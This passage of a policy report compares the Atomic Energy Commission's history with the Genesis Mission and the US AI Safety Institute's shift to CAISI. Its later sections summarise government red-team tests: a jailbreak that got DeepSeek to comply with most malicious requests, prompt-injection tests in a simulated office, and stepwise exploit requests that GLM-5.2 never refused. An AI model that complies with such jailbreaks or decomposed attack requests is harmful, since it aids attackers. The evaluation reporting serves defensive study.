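Supporters of civilian control won with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It gave the Project's factories, laboratories and bombs to an Atomic Energy Commission led by five civilians. But Congress had changed the bill before passing it. A local history from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, compares the December 1945 version with the final law. The early version called for sharing basic scientific information freely. Groves thought it too weak on security and opposed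 any transfer to civilians. In February 1946, while the bill was still in the Senate, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. By August, Congress had rewritten the statement of purpose and dropped the section on sharing basic science.

Under the final text, the Commission was to develop atomic energy for public welfare and world peace, but subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The law also set up a committee of officers to represent the military's needs. When the Commission spent most of its money on bombs, it was therefore doing what Congress had founded it to do. This was drift only from the hopes of the scientists who had lobbied for the bill, because Congress changed the purpose before the Commission had hired anyone.

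Weapons dominated, as the growth of the US stockpile shows. It held 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 170 in 1949, about 1,200 in 1953 and more than 18,000 in 1960. In the early 1950s the Commission spent about $1.1 billion on a complex at Savannah River in South Carolina to make plutonium and tritium for weapons, while the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, cost about $70 million. When a commissioner announced the plan for that station in 1953, Time's *Atomic Age New Phase* recalled the law's promise of public welfare and reported that the chief product since the law passed had been a growing pile of bombs.

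Civilian work eventually grew alongside the military work, nearly twenty years after the law had promised it. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson congratulated the Commission on giving a steadily larger part of its budget to peaceful uses, and in the same letter praised its vigorous weapons programme.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started a secret argument about whether to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

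The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed it. Six wrote that the country should never produce such a bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also thought the weapon evil, but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and considered it highly probable that the United States could detect a rival's test.

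These advisers accepted the Commission's military purpose, and their disagreement was over one bomb. In the same report, they asked the Commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to put more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), records that David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building it for the time being. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and to build the bomb if those failed. Dean objected to a public refusal mainly because it might give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

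Truman also heard from supporters of a crash programme outside the Commission, including the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the law on civilian control. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military establishment was blitzing him into it, but suggests that he had little doubt about his answer. On 31 January 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control.

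Truman also told the Commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale of the effort jointly, according to a later memorandum by the acting defence secretary, Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The Commission's five civilian members kept their offices and legal powers, but they now shared control of the largest new project with the military.

Historians and physicists still disagree about whether Truman was right to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952 and the first comparable Soviet bomb three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed hydrogen bombs, concluded that the advice Truman rejected had been basically correct. The best evidence on the other side comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design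 the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on regardless. Even if Sakharov was right, York could reply that America had enough atomic bombs to wait safely.

Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. The New York Review of Books describes how hostility towards him grew, including from the Air Force, after the committee opposed the crash programme. In 1954 the Commission held a hearing on his loyalty, and its lawyer pressed him on the report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints an exchange in which Oppenheimer admitted that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not only a rushed version of it. The commissioners, now chaired by Strauss, voted four to one to withdraw his security clearance, with Smyth dissenting. His old Communist associations were a large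 part of the case, so the hearing was not simply a punishment for his views on the bomb. But any scientist asked for advice in 1955 would have known that an opinion given in confidence could come up later in a loyalty hearing.

### Reactor safety and the promotion of reactors

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission was to both encourage the new industry and license its plants. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, critics said that an agency with both jobs was not as diligent a regulator as it should have been. This arrangement is the closest parallel in the Commission's history to a safety programme inside a department that wants more powerful AI.

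In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a report that scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had written for it on how much harm a severe reactor accident could do. The report's worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. That same year Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents, because companies would not build reactors otherwise.

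In 1964, with the liability law due for renewal, the Commission asked Brookhaven to update its 1957 study. Manufacturers were by then designing reactors several times larger than the one in that study, and the estimated damage was worse. The working papers estimated up to 45,000 deaths and a disaster area that might be the size of Pennsylvania. The Commission did not publish a revised report. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was a chemist who had signed the Franck Report twenty years earlier. In a short letter in 1965, he told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the consequences could be greater than the 1957 estimates, but he left out the figures. The papers became public only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

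The Commission had a serious reason for withholding the result. The Brookhaven team had assumed that every safeguard would fail at once, and nobody could yet calculate how likely that was, so the figure of 45,000 deaths could easily mislead people. But the same was true of the 1957 figures, which the Commission had published, so fear of public reaction to a worse result probably influenced the decision. Checking only the safety budget would not have revealed this, because the Commission had paid for the research and the scientists had done it competently.

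### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot even after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it keeps giving off heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt within minutes unless the emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and tanks, forces in more. This system became more important as reactors grew, because the building around a large reactor might not contain a melted core, according to a 1967 task force report.

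Engineers in Idaho tested a small model of such a system in 1970 and 1971. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the heated core. The Commission's staff fairly objected that the model was too small and simple to represent a real plant, but they had no full-scale test. In June 1971 the Commission issued temporary rules that relied heavily on computer calculations and required companies to show that the metal around their fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 degrees Celsius) in an accident.

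The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules, and public hearings began in January 1972. Some of the most damaging testimony came from the Commission's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied overheated fuel at Oak Ridge, said he and other specialists doubted the calculations. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wrote to the Commission's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with large experiments.

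The Oak Ridge researchers depended for funding on Milton Shaw, the official whose policies they were questioning. Shaw ran the Commission's reactor development division, which paid for both safety research and new reactors. He regarded ordinary water-cooled reactors as a finished product and thought their manufacturers should pay for most of the remaining safety work. He wanted to spend the government's money on the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, which President Nixon had made a national priority in 1971. In 1972, Robert Gillette reported in the journal *Science* that researchers blamed Shaw's division for delaying and cutting safety work, and for discouraging them from talking freely to the Commission's own regulators.

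This was displacement by the breeder rather than drift, since nobody told the Oak Ridge scientists to stop caring about accidents.

Weinberg lost his job in 1973 after 18 years as director. In his memoir he recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the atomic energy committee, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. The dispute was also about reactor design. Weinberg was an enthusiast for nuclear power, and he had spent years promoting the molten-salt reactor, which competed with Shaw's breeder for money. His removal is therefore good evidence that a laboratory director could not safely oppose the parent agency's main project, but less clear evidence that the agency punished people for safety research as such.

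### The split of 1974 and the Commission's defenders

The Commission had begun to change before Congress abolished it. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that it should no longer expect the Commission to fight its battles. In May 1973 his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. The hearings ended that summer after 125 days. In December the Commission issued final rules that lowered the temperature limit by 100 degrees Fahrenheit and tightened the assumptions behind the calculations.

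In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing and got its own research office, so that it could check the industry's safety claims independently. Weapons and reactor development went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration, along with the national laboratories, and this body became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Oak Ridge could now do safety research for a regulator that was not also responsible for promoting reactors.

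The old Commission's defenders make a reasonable case. The Commission separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961, though both still answered to the same commissioners. J. Samuel Walker, the new regulator's longtime official historian, found that the Commission had taken safety seriously while trying not to smother a young industry. During the Commission's lifetime, no accident at a commercial plant it licensed harmed the public. The emergency cooling also worked better than its critics had feared. When engineers in Idaho finally tested it on a working reactor in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted.

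But that test came more than four years after the argument, and the Commission had been licensing large plants without it. Three months after the test, a small leak occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started as designed, but operators misread the leak and cut back the water, and about half the core melted. Both sides in the hearings had concentrated on large pipe breaks, so a better-funded safety programme might have missed the danger too.

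### How much of this carries over to AI

The wartime Project is a poor model for a public AI laboratory. Its scientists were building a weapon, and the only open questions were whether it would work and what to do with it, whereas AI safety researchers produce methods that hospitals, banks and armies can all use. The army also had wartime powers over the Project's staff, so Rotblat needed permission to resign and could not give his reasons. The government owned the uranium, the factories and the bombs, but private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI project would need. A researcher who objects to a change of purpose today can move to one of those companies, probably for higher pay.

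The reactor dispute fits better on this last point, because General Electric and Westinghouse were building the reactors while the government was both promoting and regulating them. But Shaw was diverting money to a new source of electricity, not a weapon. His case supports the general fear that a parent agency's main project will push safety work aside, but gives little direct support to the narrower fear that this will happen because of a rival state. The reactor danger was also one that engineers could express as a temperature. The Commission and its critics could agree on what a test of emergency cooling should measure, whereas AI researchers have no comparable number for whether a system will escape human control.

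Secrecy makes the comparison more worrying. Outsiders learned about the Brookhaven figures through a public records law, and about the doubts at Oak Ridge through hearings where critics could question the Commission's experts. Both disclosures were possible because information about civilian reactors was mostly unclassified. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not make their objections public in these ways, and their report stayed secret until the 1970s.

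## Is the Genesis Mission a case of drift?

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It uses national laboratories that go back to the Manhattan Project. President Trump did not found it to do AI safety research, so it cannot have drifted from that purpose. A stronger complaint, made mostly by physicists, is that it has taken money from other science.

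### What Trump's order set up

Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), cites the Apollo programme instead. Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned both, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Manhattan Project comparison is looser than in the Commission's 2024 recommendation, because Trump's order does not call for AGI.

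The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a system that would connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The order calls for models that specialise in particular sciences, and for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. A chemist looking for a cheaper way to extract rare-earth metals could have a model suggest new molecules, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer, then have a robotic laboratory make and test a few. The results would go back into the model, and the cycle would start again.

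Trump told the energy secretary to pick at least 20 national challenges for the platform, in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and computer chips. The department chose 26. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, lists examples such as delivering fusion energy faster, predicting how much water is available for energy, and protecting nuclear materials from proliferation.

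Political appointees direct the work. Wright sets priorities inside the Energy Department, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, is the mission's director. Above them, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the agencies and issues guidance to keep the mission in line with national objectives, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

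The order lists the benefits Trump expected: faster discovery, stronger national security, energy dominance, more productive workers and a better return on research spending, all of which would add to American technological dominance. AI safety research is not on the list, and the word "safety" does not appear in the order. The order does have many security provisions, including rules on classified material and supply chains and strict vetting of users. These might keep spies off the platform, but they wouldn't help scientists detect results that an AI agent had made up.

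The omission matters most in biology, where the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, noted that AI, large datasets and automated laboratories all speed up research, and saw the order as a good moment to modernise oversight of dual-use work.

### Did the platform meet its deadlines?

The order's deadlines ran from January to August 2026. The list of challenges was due within 60 days and a plan for bringing in data within 120. The department had to review the country's robotic laboratories by 22 July. By 21 August, 270 days after the order, Wright had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform working on at least one challenge, if funding was available.

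By March the department had its list of challenges, and that month it invited scientists to apply for grants to work on them. In July it promised the first winners access to the platform, including AI agents, models from private companies and time on supercomputers. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the unveiling of the platform among the first year's achievements.

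The department has built and unveiled something, but it is unclear whether it demonstrated it on one of the 26 challenges by the August deadline. The deadline would have been hard to miss, because even a failed attempt would have satisfied the order.

Gil told Wilkinson in November that making existing datasets usable by AI would take a huge amount of further effort. His assessment is probably a better guide to progress than the August date, since the government's data are the platform's main advantage over a commercial chatbot.

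### How much of the money is new?

The mission had no defined budget when Trump announced it. The two largest figures since then total more than $7 billion, but they consist of money from other agencies' budgets and services that companies have promised to provide.

| Announced sum | Where it comes from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5bn | About 15 federal agencies | Money from the agencies' own budgets |
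| $2.4bn | 11 companies | AI tools and computing credits |
| $1.2bn | White House request for 2027 | Money first meant for hydrogen projects; both chambers of Congress refused |
| Up to $467.8m | Senate draft budget for 2027 | Direct funding, not yet law |
| $293m | Energy Department | Research grants |

Kratsios told a House committee in July that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac reported. Some of it may pay for AI projects that the agencies would have funded anyway and now describe as part of Genesis, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

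The Pentagon's share appears to be large. AIP reported that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027, while NASA's administrator expected the agency to contribute over $100 million across several years. If the Pentagon's pledges count towards the $5 billion, they make up about 30% of it, though most of that money was for a budget year that had not yet begun.

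The Energy Department has had trouble getting money of its own. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum, partly to run three supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. Zhang (2026) explained in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the money would be transferred from hydrogen projects that Congress had funded under President Biden. After both chambers refused, senators drafted a ceiling of $467.8 million across three offices. In late November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and the department was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding that would expire on 11 December. Gil admitted to Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission.

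Companies have pledged more. In July, the Department of Energy counted just over $800 million in commitments from its partners (*The Genesis Mission*, 2025). By October, commitments from 11 companies totalled $2.4 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its competitor AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, with Google and Anthropic among the other contributors.

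Companies presumably value their credits at the price they charge customers, so the gifts probably cost them less than the headline figure. A team also can't use credits to pay a graduate student's salary. But computing time is expensive, and a university team may never have been able to buy as much as the companies are offering. The donors belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February to work with the private sector. The consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 in November.

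### The projects and the weapons laboratories

Scientists sent in more than 5,000 applications for the Energy Department's grants. Gil told Axios that this was about two and a half times the department's previous record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July the department chose 278 projects. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

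The largest award was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project at Idaho National Laboratory. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the project's scientists want to use AI to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. In October the department added 12 large awards totaling $159 million and a few small ones, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

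Some of the national laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The department counts them together with its civilian laboratories, so its figures do not show how many of the 87 projects the weapons laboratories lead. But the New Jersey Institute of Technology's guide for applicants, *The Genesis Mission*, shows that six offices other than the NNSA issued the call for applications. Those offices covered science, minerals, environmental clean-up, nuclear energy, electricity, and fossil and geothermal energy, which suggests that the public grants are mainly civilian.

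The weapons laboratories are still closely involved. Trump's order includes national-security sites and production plants among the mission's resources, and the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described the mission as "turning science and innovation into security". In *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate*, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, the laboratory's head of weapons simulation and computing calls the mission a new way of doing science and gives a civilian example, a search for antibodies against Covid-19. The same methods could help weapons designers. Their work is mostly secret, so the public list of awards may understate the military part of the mission.

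### Is any of it AI safety research?

The large October awards went to projects in the physical and biological sciences. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes teams that will simulate a fusion device, work out RNA structures, calculate the behaviour of fundamental particles, map underground heat and design enzymes. Others will design chips for use in space or use AI to run particle accelerators. The announcement uses the new official term, "Super Intelligence", but the projects are the same kind as those from July.

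None of these examples is an AI safety project. The accelerator team will presumably have to check that its AI can run an expensive machine without damaging it, which would be reliability work, but the department mentions only speed and efficiency in its summary. The department also says Prometheus will help deliver nuclear facilities more safely, but this concerns the safety of reactors, not of AI.

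A dozen examples cannot rule out safety work among the rest of the 297 projects. Some teams probably test whether their models give correct answers, because they couldn't publish otherwise. But this report has no figure for AI safety funding, and the White House divides the $5 billion into awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities, with no category for safety.

The department does want scientists to be able to rely on the results. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* promises "trustworthy scientific output", and Gil talks about building an engine that scientists can trust. For a chemist, this means that a molecule behaves as the model predicted. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model would deceive its users or escape their control, and excellent chemical predictions would not settle either question.

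### Did Genesis take money from other research?

In March 2026 the Energy Department told scientists that it would merge its high energy physics and nuclear physics programmes. *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026), an article in *Science*, reports that every physicist the magazine spoke to expected their programme to lose money to Genesis. But Young-Kee Kim, a physicist at the University of Chicago, attributed the merger itself to staff losses, which had left the department unable to keep the same structure.

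The worry predates the merger. When the department created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing in November 2025, Cho reported fears that its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would be left with whatever research the White House did not favour. A former senior manager there suspected that the new offices might be mostly symbolic, but still thought the Office of Science was losing importance.

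*Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter to Congress from the Division of Nuclear Physics about physicists' funding worries, acknowledges that Congress gave their programme $866 million for 2026, 5% more than in 2025 and the most in its history. But *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026), a presentation by the department's physics research director, shows that research makes up only 23% of that budget, or about $199 million. Construction takes another 20%. The grants that pay for students and experiments can therefore fall even when the total budget is the largest ever.

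The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reported that money for new and renewed grants had declined in some programmes, and that moving funds into Genesis had created uncertainty for scientists whose grants were about to end. They had six weeks to apply for short Genesis grants of $500,000 to $750,000, which the department intended as a bridge to larger ones. Officials said that money might return to researchers through later awards.

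Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The officials' point about money flowing back has some merit, because universities led 60% of the first awards. But only about one application in 18 succeeded, and a physicist who had no use for AI in their experiment would have struggled to write one. Universities as a group could get their money back while many of the people who lost grants got nothing.

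The White House's 2027 budget request would cut research funding further. It would reduce the Office of Science's budget by 13%, but AAU, an association of research universities, calculated that the major research programmes would lose 34%, or $890 million. Research would lose more because the request favours facilities. Environmental modelling would lose 76% of its funding, and the remaining scientists would focus on using AI and contributing to Genesis. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kratsios had also released a report urging the government to move research money from universities to individual scientists and AI-ready systems.

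In December 2025, the Energy Sciences Coalition proposed a way to fund the mission without taking money from other research. Its *FY 2026 Office of Science Conference Statement* (2025) asked Congress to give the Office of Science $9.5 billion for its core work. Congress could then add up to $5 billion for Genesis, quantum computing, fusion and microelectronics once it had met those core needs.

Genesis has probably displaced some ordinary physics research, although the amount is disputed and staff losses and general budget cuts are partly to blame. The Atomic Energy Commission's breeder reactor drew complaints about its effect on safety research, but the complaints about Genesis have concerned other subjects, such as nuclear physics and climate science.

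AI safety researchers could still have lost money without anyone noticing. In July, the National Science Foundation was contributing to Genesis while nearly $1 billion of its own grants were delayed. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about the delay, he said he wasn't aware of the details. Some of the grants may have been for AI safety, but there is no evidence that Genesis caused the delay.

### Could the mission absorb other agencies?

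The mission could also affect safety work by redirecting the agencies that do it. Under Trump's order, Kratsios must help agencies align their AI programmes with the mission's objectives. Participating agencies must use the platform for research on the national challenges, as far as the law and their own missions allow. These provisions give the White House a way to steer an agency's research, but the agency keeps its own legal duties and budget.

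The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most relevant agency here because the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, began there. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining Genesis and would run two efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. CAISI is not one of these centres, so NIST's contribution is not evidence that Genesis has absorbed the government's AI testing. The infrastructure work could even help with safety if it includes tests of how AI fails in systems such as power grids.

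The Pentagon could have more influence on the mission than the mission has on NIST. If the Pentagon commits $1.3 billion in 2027 and Congress gives the Energy Department less than half a billion, Gil could come to depend on the Pentagon for much of what the mission can do. That would matter less if the Pentagon spent the money on its own projects. Even a large shift towards weapons would be drift from civilian science rather than from safety, and would be hard to call a complete change of purpose, since national security was one of Trump's original aims.

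### The case for calling it civilian science

Most scientists would recognise the programme Gil describes as their own. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), his goals include error-free quantum computers by 2028, commercial fusion power in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. He also wants to double what the country gets from its research spending. None of these goals requires AGI, and the first awards went to 342 institutions, which would be unlikely if the government were racing to build AGI.

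The department has also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. This is weaker evidence of a civilian purpose, since military projects can have foreign partners too. Britain, for example, was a partner in the Manhattan Project.

The budget is stronger evidence for the defenders. The Senate's draft would give the Energy Department less than a twentieth of what CFG estimates a European frontier laboratory would cost each year. The mission also relies on companies for advanced models, and the order calls for models that specialise in particular sciences. The government would need much more money and a different technical plan to compete with the companies that are now giving it credits.

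It is harder to argue that the mission is unrelated to a race. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Gil warned at an event in April that the United States must not fall behind China in scientific discovery with AI. That race is to make discoveries rather than to build AGI, but winning it is still a national-security capability goal, and the mission has had that goal alongside its civilian ones since Trump signed the order.

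The platform could also serve a later government that did want AGI. The order calls for enough computing power to train large models and for agents that can automate research. If those agents learn to plan and run experiments in chemistry, engineers could adapt them to run experiments on AI.

Congress may get a chance to set limits on such uses. Gil wants lawmakers to establish the mission permanently in law, and IFP has urged them to insist on concrete goals before they support it. Congress could use that law to require tests of the mission's AI agents and set aside money for safety research, neither of which Trump included in his order.

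## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has renamed it twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests companies' models and has never had a model of its own. Unlike the Genesis Mission, it was founded to work on AI safety, so a lasting change in its work could count as drift.

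By November 2026, the institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing test results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, now decided which models counted as dangerously good at hacking. But the institute's security work began before Trump returned to office, and it still does some ordinary safety research.

### Safety science and security tests, 2023–2024

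President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department several AI tasks. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the department created the institute a month later to help with them and placed it inside NIST, the government's standards laboratory. In May 2024 the institute set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good safety practices, and support other organisations working on the subject.

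The Commerce Department summed up its thinking in two principles: the benefits of AI depend on safety, and safety depends on science. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". That presumably excluded China, so the institute was never entirely neutral between countries.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Even at the start, the institute's published work was mostly about what models could do, and much less about whether they would deceive users.

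Biden gave the institute a formal security role in a memorandum of October 2024. The memorandum made the Commerce Department the main contact for AI companies on "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", as quoted by the Center for Health Security (2024). The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, FedScoop reported. According to Lawfare, the tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction). The memorandum also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities.

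A month later the institute became chair of a new group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members, which included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They were to test models together for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks and for "conventional military capabilities". The group's stated aims were to keep America ahead in AI and to prevent adversaries from misusing American technology, which would have suited the next administration equally well.

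The institute's turn to security therefore began about three months before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. But in 2024 the institute had a broader scientific programme alongside its security work, and the NSA was one member of a taskforce that the institute chaired.

### Three mission statements

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, but the institute continued. On 3 June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the institute's new name and mission. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

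MeriTalk, a government technology news site, took Lutnick to mean that the centre would not abandon safety concerns. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick wanted the centre to hold models to national-security standards while freeing companies from standards imposed in the name of national security.

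The second renaming followed Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence", which applies across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST had changed its general AI web page, *Super intelligence*, by 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. NIST gives the centre's present mission on another page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

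| | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI | Same |
| Testing | Voluntary, unclassified, before release | Voluntary and unclassified | Same |
| Risks named | Cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy | Cyber, biological, chemical | Same |
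| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Aim abroad | Rules from societies that uphold human rights | US dominance of standards; resistance to burdensome foreign regulation | Same |

The 2026 statement copies the 2025 one almost word for word. "SI" replaces "AI", and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now refer to NIST staff in general. The name CAISSI therefore does not reflect a change of purpose. The purpose changed in June 2025, and that change was still in effect in December 2026.

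The biggest loss was the goal of advancing safety science. The word "safety" does not appear in the centre's list of tasks. System autonomy was also dropped from the named risks. Of the four, it was the closest to the worry that a model might escape human control. Staff may still study autonomy, because the new list opens with "such as", but doing so is no longer an explicit part of their mission.

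Lutnick added several tasks that come from trade policy and rivalry with China. The centre now has to assess the state of international competition in AI, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and whether adversaries' models contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control. It also has to guard American companies against foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A negotiator with that goal has a reason to oppose a better proposal from Europe, although an American-led standard could still be a good one.

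Much of the practical work continued. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with companies, writes guidelines for building secure systems and develops tests with other agencies. The TRAINS taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. If the guidelines stop an attacker's email from taking over a hospital's AI assistant, they count as safety research regardless of the centre's name.

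### The tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The centre's best-known publications under Trump are about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases capable models as open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for Communist Party talking points. The centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

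Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

The hacking test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable version and the fix, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible goals, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57%.

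In another test, GLM-5.2 worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, where the testers had hidden instructions from an imaginary attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. The testers then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed ones.

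The safeguard results were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when the testers asked it to build working attacks step by step and didn't state a bad motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

The testers seem to have treated the Chinese model fairly. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. They also repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that they had set the model up properly. A business choosing a model could use this report, even though it comes from a centre with orders to secure American dominance.

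The work still has a more mixed purpose than it did in 2024. The main chart plots the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and the background section covers Z.ai's revenue and its stock-market value of about $65 billion. Unlike a safety engineer, an official following a rival's industry needs those figures.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

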